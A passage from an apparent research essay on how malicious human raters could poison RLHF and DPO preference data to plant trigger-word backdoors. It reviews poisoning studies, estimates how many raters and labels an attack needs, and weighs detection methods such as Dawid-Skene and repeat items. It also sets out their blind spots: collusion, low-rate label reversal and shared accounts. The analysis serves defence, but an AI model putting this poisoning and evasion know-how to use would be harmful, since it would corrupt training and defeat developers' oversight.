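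At 44 per cent accuracy, the reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 56 per cent of cases, which is still close to chance and a weak signal for training a language model. With 5 per cent of the comparisons altered, it scored the harmful answer higher in about 72 per cent of cases, about as often as it normally scores the harmless answer higher.

The final language model was harder to corrupt than the reward model. Rando and Tramèr gave it 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, and the backdoor did not appear in either model size until they had altered 5 per cent of the data. At 4 per cent, the reward model already scored the harmful answer higher about 70 per cent of the time. During reinforcement learning, the language model has to write a harmful answer to a prompt with the trigger before the reward model can reinforce it, and it has few opportunities to do so if few prompts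 contain the trigger.

The 5 per cent threshold depends on the set-up. Three per cent was enough when reinforcement learning went through the prompts twice, though the backdoor was weaker. It was also enough when the altered conversations were all about murder, but then the backdoor worked mainly on that subject. Rando and Tramèr also assume that the developer uses the same prompts to train the reward model and the language model. If the developer uses different prompts for the language model, the trigger may never appear in its training. This precaution requires no information about raters. Rando and Tramèr say that an attacker might find even 5 per cent impractical.

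### Other aims and newer training methods

A saboteur might want to change the model for everyone instead of planting a backdoor. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, tried to make a model's answers longer, which would raise costs for customers who pay by length. They reversed 5 per cent of the labels in a harmlessness dataset of about 330,000 comparisons, or about 16,500 labels. The resulting model gave a longer answer than the clean one to 73.1 per cent of test prompts, while the reward model's accuracy on safety fell by only one percentage point. But they had selected the most useful labels from the whole dataset. When they chose at random among comparisons in which the shorter answer had won, the share of longer answers fell to 57.1 per cent. An ordinary rater can't pick from everyone's work, so this attack better suits someone at the vendor.

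Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, tried to make a model praise or criticise a chosen subject, such as Coca-Cola or refugees. They added comparisons amounting to 1 to 5 per cent of the original data. In most experiments, one round of training on the answers the reward model scored highest was enough to double the frequency of the wanted opinions. Here too the attacker had an advantage over an ordinary rater, because the attacker supplied the winning answers as well as the labels. *Best-of-Venom* considers an outsider contaminating a public dataset, but someone hired to write answers could attempt something similar.

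Both studies used reward models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) doesn't use one, so a malicious rater can influence the model more directly. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested both methods on Llama 3 and three sizes of Qwen3. They first trained each model on demonstrations, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests, and then on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. The table gives results for DPO on the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters. The counts in brackets assume that they used all of the roughly 42,500 comparisons.

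| Refusal demonstrations altered | Preference labels altered | Harmful answers to prompts with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% (180) | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% (640) | 92.8% |
| None | 2% (850) | 100% |
| 2% (90) | 0.5% (210) | 60.8% |
| 0.5% (23) | 1% (425) | 100% |

Corrupt demonstrations alone did not leave a working backdoor, because later training on honest preference labels suppressed it. But 23 corrupt demonstrations combined with 425 corrupt labels worked as well as 850 corrupt labels alone. One person who both wrote demonstrations and compared answers might be able to carry out the combined attack.

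Two saboteurs would help each other much less if they had not agreed on a trigger. When Sanderson and colleagues used one trigger in the demonstrations and another in the preference labels, each had a separate effect, and a prompt containing both produced about the same result as the later trigger alone.

Training with a reward model was again more resistant. Altering 5 per cent of the preference labels or altering the demonstrations had almost no effect alone, but doing both produced a backdoor in the larger models, though not in the smallest. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 result, because Rando and Tramèr, who also trained their starting model on the altered data, state that the attack works without that step. The newer models or the different demonstrations might explain the disagreement. Until someone repeats the two experiments under the same conditions, 5 per cent is an uncertain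 estimate of the share of labels an attacker would need to alter.

DPO is not always easy to corrupt, either. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports an experiment with 10 per cent poisoned pairs in which two models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in 98.7 and 99.6 per cent of cases. But when given new prompts, they only sometimes wrote the kind of answer the attacker wanted. DPO teaches a model to make one answer more likely relative to another, so the preferred answer can still be unlikely overall.

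Some current training uses no preference labels. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that Sanderson and colleagues discuss, compares the scores of several answers to the same prompt. When fixed rules supply those scores, for example by checking the result of a calculation, a dishonest rater has no label to falsify. Whoever writes the rules still influences every score, as the author of a rubric does.

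### From shares to people

The share of labels an attack must corrupt is hard to interpret without knowing how many people produced the labels. The next table converts three results into numbers of raters, assuming each conspirator would corrupt all of their labels if necessary.

| How raters divide the work | Average share per rater | To reach 0.5% (reward model misled) | To reach 2% (backdoor through DPO) | To reach 5% (backdoor through RLHF in 2023) |
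|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 raters, equal shares | 0.1% | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| 100 raters, equal shares | 1% | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 40 raters, equal shares | 2.5% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 raters supply 80% | 4% | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The last row comes from the project that produced the data in these experiments. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic invited US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to talk to its models. When the company first checked their work, roughly 20 people had supplied about 80 per cent of the data. Anthropic kept working with those whose conversations it found sophisticated and varied, and did not select raters by whether their labels agreed with anyone else's.

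If the harmlessness comparisons were divided the same way, each of the 20 raters supplied about 1,700 on average. One average rater could have reached the 2 per cent needed for DPO by corrupting half of those labels. Bai and colleagues say a typical conversation had about four comparisons, so 850 labels would have taken about 210 conversations. Two average raters could have reached 5 per cent together. These are rough estimates, because the 80 per cent figure also covers helpfulness data and the workforce changed during the project.

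Controlling 5 per cent of the feedback may therefore require only two people. Similarly, 50 accounts could belong to fewer than 50 people. A developer without rater and identity records can't tell which row of the table applies.

Large companies probably employ many more raters now, which lowers each rater's average share of the labels. That share can still be large within a specialised subject. If ten physicians supply all the labels on medical questions, each controls on average a tenth of the human feedback on medicine used to train the reward model, regardless of how many raters work on other subjects. The experiments above don't establish how many labels an attacker would need in that situation.

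### A percentage or a fixed number

These conversions assume that the attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that this assumption fails for other kinds of training data.

Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted documents in the training text that taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the 600-million-parameter models and 0.00016 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter models.

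Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained existing models on demonstrations. They varied the dataset size from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the dataset. In one test, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch from English to German after the trigger. The attack's success rate passed 80 per cent with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes.

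For harmful requests to Llama 3.1, the researchers fitted a formula in which success depends on the number of poisoned examples, β, and the size of the dataset, n:

success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

To keep the success rate constant, the attacker has to keep 0.86^β × ln n constant. When n rises from 1,000 to 100,000, ln n grows by two-thirds, from 6.9 to 11.5, so β must rise by ln(11.5/6.9) / ln(1/0.86), or about 3.4. The attacker needs three or four more examples to compensate for a hundred times as much data. Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different measurements could produce a different formula, so this one is better as a description of their results than as a forecast.

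If preference labels behaved in the same way, a larger dataset would offer little protection. Suppose a developer collects a million labels from 1,000 raters, each of whom supplies 1,000. An attacker who needs to control 5 per cent of the labels needs 50,000 of them, from 50 raters. But if the 2,130 labels that made up 5 per cent of Anthropic's data were enough for a dataset of any size, three raters could supply them, and one rater could supply the 850 labels that worked for DPO. Hiring more raters to dilute each one's influence would then give the developer no protection and more people to vet.

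The result can't be assumed to hold for preference labels. A poisoned document or demonstration contains the text that the attacker wants the model to write, whereas a preference label only favours one of two existing answers, and in RLHF it affects the model only through the reward model.

The design of the harmful-request experiments also limits what they show. Souly and colleagues always included as many refusals of harmful requests as poisoned examples, and enlarged the dataset by adding harmless material. A larger set of harmlessness comparisons would also contain more honest judgments about harmful requests, which might counteract the attack. The language-switching test did not have this limitation, because all its clean examples showed the model answering in English.

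The evidence from preference labels is limited and mixed. In one run, Rando and Tramèr trained a model on about 2,550 altered prompts, by making two passes through data that was 3 per cent altered. In another, they used about 2,130, by making one pass through data that was 5 per cent altered. The backdoor was weaker in the first run, and they suggest that the share of altered data matters more than the number of altered prompts. But training twice on 1,275 prompts may have less effect than training once on 2,130 different ones.

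Baumgärtner and colleagues' results seem to favour a fixed number over a fixed share, but the two datasets they used aren't fairly comparable. They added 2,000 comparisons to a dataset of 44,000 and 3,500 to one of 349,000. The poisoned share was more than four times as large in the smaller dataset, yet the two sets of reward models preferred the planted answers to the original winners about equally often, in 88 and 90 per cent of cases. But even without poisoning, reward models trained on the larger dataset preferred such answers 65 per cent of the time, against 22 per cent for the smaller one. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues, which found that an attacker may have to add a large set of false preferences to mislead a model trained on a fixed dataset.

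A direct test would hold the number of corrupt labels fixed while increasing the number of honest ones. Souly and colleagues note that earlier studies of attacks on this phase of training, including Rando and Tramèr's, did not run such a test.

### Whether the backdoor would last

An attacker also needs the backdoor to survive later training. Souly and colleagues did not assess whether theirs would persist through realistic safety training. In a small test, 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly weakened the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training almost eliminated it in an open model. Clean training was less effective in *Thought-Transfer* (2026), where a small Qwen model learned unwanted behaviour from poisoned examples of reasoning. The attack still succeeded more than half the time after DPO on 10,000 clean pairs, though those pairs taught mathematics and did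 not target the unwanted behaviour.

Later training protects a developer better against malicious demonstration writers than against malicious raters who compare answers, because training on preference labels usually comes after training on demonstrations. Sanderson and colleagues also tested DPO followed by reinforcement learning with a reward model. Honest DPO labels largely removed a backdoor introduced through the demonstrations, but a backdoor introduced through the DPO labels persisted to the end of training. In the latter test, the attacker had also corrupted 5 per cent of the reward model's data.

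All of this evidence comes from researchers who altered the data themselves. Rando and Tramèr, Souly and colleagues, and Sanderson and colleagues report no confirmed case of a rater planting a backdoor in a deployed model. The contractor who deliberately chose bad answers committed sabotage, but that is not evidence of a backdoor. Souly and colleagues write that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply training data, and that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of planting text on the public web. The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because a successful backdoor would stay hidden until somebody used the trigger.

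## Can rater records expose a saboteur?

Cox (2026) reported on the news site 404 Media that several contractors had lost their work on OpenAI's models because they used AI to do it (*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, 22 September 2026). Cox interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents. According to one document, some projects had more than ten thousand workers. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they said was a termination letter, in which the employer questioned the "authenticity" of their work.

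A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, described sabotaging their ratings by either choosing answers at random or deliberately choosing the worst one. They doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too. If this anonymous self-report is true, at least one rater has tried to damage the models they were paid to improve, but we can't infer from it how many others do the same.

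Vendors already look for AI use by studying one person's work as a whole. Under the instructions that Cox obtained, reviewers may not use AI-detection tools, which the instructions call unreliable, and are asked to judge "the overall pattern, not one clue". Reviewers watch for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and tasks finished very quickly. To see an overall pattern, they need to know which pieces of work came from the same person, and a rater record provides that. A saboteur who compares answers leaves less evidence, because a preference label contains no prose and any pattern has to come from the choices themselves.

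### Estimating each rater's errors

In the late 1970s, Dawid and Skene proposed a statistical method for finding such patterns. A developer with conflicting labels doesn't know which labels are right or which raters are reliable, but knowing either would help to work out the other. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) describes how the method starts with a guess at the true labels and uses it to estimate each rater's errors. It then uses those error estimates to improve the guess, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle.

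The estimate for each rater is a table called a confusion matrix, which gives the chance of each rating for each true label. One rater might label 95 per cent of safe answers correctly but only 60 per cent of unsafe ones. Another might be right 78 per cent of the time on both. Their overall accuracy could be almost the same, but only the first is biased towards rating answers as safe.

The tables turn a set of votes into a probability for each possible label k:

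P(true label is k, given the votes) ∝ d(k) × A₁(vote 1, k) × A₂(vote 2, k) × A₃(vote 3, k) × …

Here d(k) is the share of all items whose true label is k, and A₁(vote 1, k) is the chance that the first rater would give that vote if the true label were k. The sign ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to one.

Suppose half of all answers are safe. Raters A and B are right 80 per cent of the time, and rater C is right 20 per cent of the time, as a rater might be who understands the task but usually mislabels answers on purpose. A and B call an answer "safe" and C calls it "unsafe". If the answer is safe, the probability of these three votes is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.512, because C mislabels 80 per cent of safe answers. If it is unsafe, the probability is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008. The probability that the answer is safe is therefore 0.512 / 0.520, or 0.985. C's "unsafe" vote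 makes the developer more confident that the answer is safe, because a rater who is wrong 80 per cent of the time provides as much information as one who is right 80 per cent of the time.

Without the IDs, the developer would know at best that the three raters average 60 per cent accuracy. Treating each vote as 60 per cent accurate gives 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 for "safe" and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 for "unsafe", so the probability of "safe" drops to 0.60.

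The developer can estimate the figures of 80 and 20 per cent from the raters' verdicts. Suppose the three raters have judged the same many thousands of answers, and that one accuracy figure describes each of them adequately. The developer first treats the majority verdict as the truth. A and B each match it 84 per cent of the time and C matches it 48 per cent of the time, so at first C seems to be guessing at random. When the developer weights the votes by these figures and estimates again, its estimate of C's accuracy falls to 32 per cent. The estimate falls to 26 and then 23 per cent over the next two rounds and eventually settles at 20, while those for A and B settle at 80.

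Ibrahim and colleagues reproduce a comparison on three real datasets that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had labelled.

| Dataset | Items | Raters | Wrong labels, majority vote | Wrong labels, Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text Retrieval Conference | 19,033 | 762 | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| Bluebird | 108 | 39 | 21.3% | 12.0% |
| Recognizing Textual Entailment | 800 | 164 | 10.3% | 7.3% |

Rater IDs can improve labels, but they don't guarantee it. Three other methods in the same comparison also used the IDs and did worse than a majority vote on at least one dataset. The comparison measured how well each method recovered the right answers, not how well it caught saboteurs.

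### Where the method breaks down

Dawid-Skene estimates raters' error rates by comparing their labels on the same items. Under mild conditions, groups of three raters who have judged enough items in common are sufficient to do this for every rater. Preference datasets often lack that overlap. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had one rater, as did those in Anthropic's public dataset, and a developer can't tell from a single label whether the rater was wrong. A developer could create some overlap by sending one item in ten to three raters, which would add 20 per cent to the number of labels and make a quarter of each rater's labels comparable with other people's.

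Collusion is harder to deal with because the method assumes that, for a given true label, each rater errs independently of the others. If A and B err independently, are each 80 per cent accurate and agree, the odds that they are right are 16 to 1. If B copies A, B's vote adds nothing and the odds are 4 to 1, but a developer who doesn't know about the copying will still calculate 16 to 1. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that honest raters with similar training may also err in similar ways.

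Now suppose A and B agree to reverse every label, and only C is honest. The votes are equally consistent with A and B being usually right and C usually wrong, or with the reverse. Researchers choose between these explanations by assuming that raters are mostly right, so a developer who did the same here would trust the two saboteurs and distrust the honest rater.

Rater records can help an auditor notice collusion. Two independent raters who are each 80 per cent accurate should agree on about 68 per cent of items with two possible labels, so a pair who agree on 95 per cent should be examined more closely. Some versions of the method first sort raters into groups whose answers are correlated. In a simulation with 80 raters in four groups, these versions recovered the labels more accurately than the ordinary ones. But an auditor would still have to find out why the raters in a group agree,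 since a shared training course could produce the same correlation as a conspiracy.

### Sabotage on a small scale

The basic method also assumes that a rater's error rates are the same on every item. A saboteur who wants to keep the job has good reason to work honestly most of the time. Take a rater who is normally 80 per cent accurate and reverses 2 per cent of their labels at random. Some of the reversals will correct honest mistakes, so accuracy falls only to

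0.98 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.788, or 78.8 per cent.

To notice a drop of 1.2 percentage points, a developer has to measure accuracy with an error smaller than the drop. The standard error of an accuracy estimate from n checked labels is about √(0.8 × 0.2 / n), or 0.4/√n. The drop equals two standard errors when 0.8/√n = 0.012, which requires about 4,400 checked labels from this one rater. The table shows the same calculation for other rates of sabotage.

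| Share of labels reversed | Resulting accuracy | Checked labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 68% | 44 |
| 10% | 74% | 180 |
| 5% | 77% | 710 |
| 2% | 78.8% | 4,400 |
| 1% | 79.4% | 17,800 |

If a saboteur reverses half as many labels, the developer must check four times as many to detect the sabotage. The average InstructGPT rater did about 825 ranking tasks. If each task had been a single choice and the developer had checked every one, a rater could have reversed 38 before their agreement rate fell two standard errors below normal.

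Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the developer already knows the rater's normal accuracy, which someone who sabotages from the first day never reveals. With the cut-off at two standard errors, half of the saboteurs in each row would still score above it by luck, and about 23 in every 1,000 honest raters would fall below it. In a large workforce with few saboteurs, most flagged raters would be honest.

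However, a saboteur this cautious may not achieve much alone. In the experiments on Anthropic's harmlessness data, planting a backdoor took at least hundreds of corrupt labels. If 40 raters had shared those 42,500 comparisons equally, one rater would have had to reverse 80 per cent of their labels to supply the 850 that were enough to backdoor a model trained with direct preference optimisation. That rater's accuracy would have been 32 per cent, which a developer could have spotted by checking a few dozen of their labels. So if somebody checks the labels, rater records make it difficult for one person to do serious damage unnoticed. They offer much less protection against a group who each reverse a few.

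Checking only accuracy also misses what the reversed labels have in common. The attacker Rando and Tramèr imagined puts a secret word into the prompts. Twenty such labels among 1,000 would hardly change the rater's accuracy, but a developer who counted the words in each rater's prompts might notice that this rater chose the harmful answer all 20 times they used a certain odd word. A search of the pooled data could find the same word without rater IDs. The rater record would reduce the number of words to examine, and it would help more if honest users sometimes typed that word too.

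### Raters who are entitled to disagree

The calculations so far assume that every label is either right or wrong. But two careful people can disagree about which answer to the wedding poem prompt is better, and then there is no correct label to check R-5093 against.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, studied how a company could monitor raters under these conditions. They described each rater by a single number, η (eta), the share of comparisons the rater considers carefully. On the rest, the rater picks at random. They asked how many labels an expert would have to inspect to distinguish a rater who meets a target for η from one who falls below a lower threshold.

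In three of the four preference datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, an ideal inspector who knew how the whole population would divide on each comparison would have to check roughly 100 to 500 labels per rater to tell careful raters from careless ones. A real expert would need more. Most comparisons in these three datasets were close calls, so careful and careless raters made similar choices. In the fourth dataset, the better answer was mostly clear and far fewer checks were enough. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, a company might have to inspect several hundred of them every week. Liu and colleagues remark that a company that could afford this could hire the experts to do the labelling instead, but would then have to work out how to assess the experts.

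A simpler test counts how often the rater and the expert agree:

chance of agreement = (1 + c × η) / 2

The number c measures how closely the expert's preferences match those of a careful rater. It is 1 if they always choose the same answer and 0 if their choices are unrelated. Suppose the comparisons are close, so c is 0.2. A rater who is always careful will agree with the expert 60 per cent of the time, and one who is careful with four comparisons in five will agree 58 per cent of the time. Separating these two rates by two standard errors would take about 2,400 inspected labels.

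As an alternative, Liu and colleagues propose giving the rater some of the same comparisons twice. The chance that the two answers match is (1 + η × (1 − δ)) / 2, where δ (delta) allows for honest changes of mind. If δ is 0.1, the always careful rater repeats their choice 95 per cent of the time and the other rater 86 per cent. About two dozen repeated comparisons are enough to tell them apart. The company doesn't need an expert or a second rater, but it does need to know that both answers came from the same person.

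This works well on tired or lazy raters, the only kind the study models. A rater who deliberately reverses every choice will give the same reversed answers the second time and score the same 95 per cent as the best rater in the company. A rater who notices the repeat can also copy their earlier answer. The second half of the study shows how to tie pay to the results of monitoring. A bonus might persuade a bored rater to read more carefully, but it gives a saboteur less reason to stop.

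Removing raters for inconsistency can also change the results. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that filtering out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Whether the new verdicts are better depends on whether the people removed had real opinions that they expressed inconsistently, or no opinion.

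### What happens when a developer filters by behaviour

The best direct evidence on this kind of filtering comes from *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether common methods could pick out "spammers", meaning people who had already failed other quality checks, in two datasets. In the first, DICES-350, all 123 raters, including 19 spammers, judged the same 350 items for harmful language on a three-point scale. In the second, 207 Mechanical Turk workers, including 40 spammers, answered 16 survey questions about their experiences of crowdwork on a seven-point scale.

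The researchers ranked the raters by three scores. MACE, a relative of Dawid-Skene, estimates how often each rater gives the true answer instead of following a spamming pattern. CrowdTruth measures how much each rater agrees with the others, allowing for ambiguous items. Cohen's kappa, averaged over every pair of raters, measures agreement beyond chance. The researchers then removed the lowest-ranked raters, a few more each time, and compared the results with those from removing raters at random.

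None of the methods worked well. On the survey, no method classified people more accurately than removing nobody, which is right about 81 per cent of the time because most people are honest. On DICES-350, MACE and Cohen's kappa beat that baseline, but only when they removed fewer than a tenth of the raters. They were most accurate when they removed 2 to 4 per cent, or two to five of the 123 raters, although the dataset contained 19 spammers.

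When more than about 5 per cent of raters were removed, every method moved the average label further from what the honest raters had said. Most methods also narrowed the range of opinion, CrowdTruth most of all, because the people they removed were often honest raters with minority views.

Fleisig and colleagues traced much of the trouble to wrong assumptions about how spammers behave. Most real spammers were statistically indistinguishable from honest raters. The few who stood out gave the same answer repeatedly, whereas the methods worked best on simulated spammers who answered at random. Someone who answers "no" to everything agrees with the majority whenever most people say no, and can therefore score higher on agreement than a thoughtful dissenter.

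A saboteur has even more reason than a spammer to look normal, so these results probably overstate how easily such methods would find one. But the results come from only two datasets, neither of which contains comparisons between pairs of answers, and the lists of known spammers could contain mistakes. The researchers deliberately tested only methods that use raters' answers. They expect that working times, past acceptance rates and test questions with known answers would help, and a vendor could attach all of these to a rater ID.

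The study was also limited by missing records. The researchers considered 22 datasets and found only two that still contained the spammers' answers and had several raters per question. They wrote to the creators of others, but the rejected answers were often gone. Deleting a dismissed rater's labels cleans the training data but also destroys the examples needed to build a better detector. Developers could avoid this loss by keeping the labels in a separate file, marked as excluded.

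Anthropic filtered its raters only lightly in 2022. Coyne quotes the company as explaining that it banned a small number for very poor work and hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as good a return as a smaller dataset with more checking. Light filtering is close to what Fleisig and colleagues' results would support, and it protects honest dissenters, but it would not remove a saboteur who avoids very poor work.

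Even when a rater's labels really are unusual, the cause may be innocent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions could systematically shift honest raters' labels, and presents this as a claim for others to test. If R-5093's choices change in March, a reviewer should check whether the vendor shortened the time per task that month before suspecting the rater.

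### Working back from one bad label

Rater records are much more useful once somebody has found a bad label by other means, such as an influence score, a trigger word that turned up in testing or a tip from a colleague. Suppose 1,000 raters split 42,500 comparisons equally. With rater records, the developer can pull out the 43 or so labels that came from the same person and, at a minute per label, check them in less than an hour. Without the records, the developer would have to check all 42,500, which would take one person about four months.

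The saving is smaller when a few people do most of the rating. For one of the 20 or so people who did most of Anthropic's early rating, the developer would have to read around 1,700 labels. That would take 28 hours, which is still a small amount of work for a company.

A search for a saboteur needs to start from a label that is suspicious for some reason besides being wrong. If the 1,000 raters are normally 80 per cent accurate, their honest mistakes account for about 8,500 of the 42,500 labels. A saboteur who reverses all their own labels adds about 34 wrong ones. A developer who picks a wrong label at random and looks up who gave it will find the saboteur about once in 250 tries. A label that rewards a harmful answer to a prompt containing a strange word is a far better place to start, because honest raters rarely produce one by accident.

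The developer's next findings depend on how often the rater cheated. About 34 of an honest rater's 43 labels should be good, compared with about nine of a full-time saboteur's, so anyone who read them would notice the difference. A rater who reverses 2 per cent of their labels will have reversed one of the 43 at most, and the developer has already found it. Like the statistical tests, retrospective searches therefore work against people who cheat often or produce many labels, but offer little against someone who does neither.

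The search can also lead to other people. After finding the odd word in R-5093's prompts, the developer could look for other raters who used it. The developer could also ask the vendor to check its identity records for accounts that belong to the same person or pay into the same bank account.

Mercor told Cox that when it confirms an expert has used AI for a task, it immediately removes that person from the project. This protects later data, but the developer may already have labels the person delivered earlier. The developer can find those labels only if each one carries an ID that the vendor can match to that person.

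### Whose work an ID records

All of this assumes that each ID stands for one person, which is doubtful because people trade accounts. *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an undercover investigation by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, found people on Facebook and WhatsApp buying, selling and renting accounts on Outlier and similar services. Pay explains most of the demand. Outlier's rates vary by country, so a worker in Kenya can earn more through an account registered in Europe or North America, and the account's owner can take a share without doing any of the work. When the reporters advertised 40 per cent of an account's earnings to anyone who would work on it, one applicant replied that a Canadian owner was already giving him half.

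Much of the reporting relies on claims by people who were trying to sell accounts. One man said he prepared ten false accounts a day. Another took $100 from the reporters, asked for more and never delivered an account, so some of the sellers are scammers. A man who said he managed a team of workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. If that's true, Outlier catches some of these accounts, but one manager was able to run dozens before it blocked them.

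Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass an identity check, and that it investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them where necessary. It did not directly say whether it can be certain that the person who signed up is the one doing the tasks.

Nobody has a reliable count of traded accounts. *AI training is booming*, a summary of Business Insider reporting, reports at least 100 Facebook groups offering real or fake accounts, about 40 of which Meta removed. It also mentions internal records of Scale AI's efforts against such fraud. Biometric Update's *ID renting big problem for gig economy* describes a 2026 survey by the credit agency TransUnion in which one in four gig workers had rented or sold access to an account. The survey covered drivers, couriers and carers as well as online freelancers, and TransUnion sells identity checks, so the figure is a poor guide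 to how many raters do this.

A shared account can hide a saboteur because its accuracy is an average over everyone who uses it. Suppose three members of a family share an account and do equal amounts of work. Two are right 80 per cent of the time, and the third reverses labels on purpose and is right 20 per cent of the time. The account is then right 60 per cent of the time, which leaves the developer where it would have been without IDs in the example of A, B and C. It would probably dismiss all three people or none of them. Timestamps might separate the family members' labels if they worked in regular shifts.

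A rater with a verified passport may be pasting both answers into a chatbot and copying its verdict. The developer would then have AI feedback recorded under a person's ID, with no record of which model produced it. If ten raters use the same chatbot, they will share its mistakes and agree unusually often. A developer who weights raters by agreement would give them more weight than raters who judged the answers themselves. The speed of the work might still reveal such a rater.

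Vendors can respond by checking identities more often, but this reduces raters' privacy. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Scale AI has rejected complaints about its monitoring of Outlier workers, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. But even a perfect check would only establish who a person is, so the fourth contractor could have passed one every morning and still chosen the worst answer.

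Identity checks matter most against one person with many accounts. Nobody has accused the manager with 40 blocked accounts of anything worse than fraud over pay. But if someone supplied 1,000 labels through each of 40 working accounts and reversed 2 per cent, that would make 800 corrupt labels, close to the 850 used to plant a backdoor in one experiment. It isn't known whether that number would be enough in a larger dataset. Each account would be 78.8 per cent accurate, and a developer would need to check more than its 1,000 labels to detect a problem. If identity records showed that one person was behind all 40 accounts, the developer could test their 40,000 labels together, and checking 4,400 would be enough.

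## How far alignment claims depend on the quality of raters

Most poor labels probably come from honest raters. A rater can misread the guidelines, know too little about medicine to judge a dosage, or have no real preference between two comments on a wedding poem. How much these labels weaken a developer's alignment claim depends on what the developer wanted the raters for.

### A different record for each role

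Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' judgment, giving evidence and exercising authority. Each role has its own way of selecting and checking raters. Coyne doesn't discuss record-keeping, but each kind of check needs particular records.

OpenAI used the InstructGPT raters to extend its own judgment. Coyne quotes its researchers as writing "we are aligning to our preferences", and notes that they generally turned away applicants who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. An auditor of such a project has to check whether the labels match the guidelines. If 90 per cent of them do, comparing a random sample of 400 with the designers' verdicts would measure that rate to within about three percentage points. The auditor needs the guidelines and the designers' verdicts, but no information about the raters. If the guidelines put candour first, the label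 that favoured the flattering answer about the poem is wrong regardless of who gave it.

Raters who judge whether a dose of medicine is correct are answering a factual question, so the auditor needs proof of their competence. That proof has to be attached to the labels, because a certificate in a personnel file doesn't show who judged the dosage questions. Each label could carry a code for "passed the pharmacology test", which would be enough without identifying the rater. The auditor would need an identity record only to check that the person who passed the test is also the one doing the rating.

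Raters can also give evidence about what a community finds offensive, as people do in an opinion poll, and the auditor then needs to know how the developer recruited them. Coyne points out that agreement between raters, a common measure of quality, is unsuitable here because the developer wants to measure how opinions differ. The InstructGPT raters' 73 per cent agreement is therefore relevant to their quality only if they were all supposed to apply OpenAI's preferences rather than represent the public.

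Treating raters as an authority calls for the most detailed records. Coyne argues that a lone rater has no authority, but that a random or representative group might have it, like a small legislature, if the company agrees to follow the group's decisions. He recommends this role for politically contested matters, such as whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. To check a claim that the public decided, an auditor would have to know how the developer drew the group, who refused to take part and how many labels each person gave. Pseudonymous IDs would show whether anyone voted many times from one account, and identity records would show whether anyone held several accounts. The auditor would also need a log, kept in the signal record, of the verdicts that the company overruled.

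Jury learning, one of Coyne's examples of the authority role, can't work without rater records. A system learns to predict how each rater would judge an item, and the developer then chooses which kinds of people sit on the "jury" and in what proportion.

Developers don't always keep raters to one role. Coyne calls it misattribution when a company's methods contradict its description of the raters' role. For example, a company might say that its model reflects the community's standards after dismissing every rater who disagreed with its staff. An auditor would need the selection rules and the reasons for dismissals to discover this, but not necessarily the raters' names. Mild conflicts are common. In its 2022 project, Anthropic let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, but it also kept a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, through which the researchers' opinions could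 reach the raters.

### The latitude that guidelines leave

The InstructGPT guidelines told raters to check that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne observes that a rater could take this as a request to apply company policy, personal judgment or community standards. The rater also had to decide what to do when a helpful answer was slightly harmful.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this latitude discretion and compare it to that of judges, who also apply broad principles to unforeseen cases. They measured it with 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, which collected principles from the public. For each principle, GPT-4o judged which of two answers followed it better, or whether neither did. The principles counted as agreeing if at least one favoured an answer and none favoured the other. They counted as conflicting if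 they favoured different answers, and someone then had to choose between the principles.

The principles conflicted in only about 15 to 20 per cent of pairs. In the rest, they agreed or favoured neither answer. But where they agreed, human raters chose the other answer in 28.9 per cent of cases in Anthropic's harmlessness data and 14.4 per cent in PKU-SafeRLHF, another public safety dataset.

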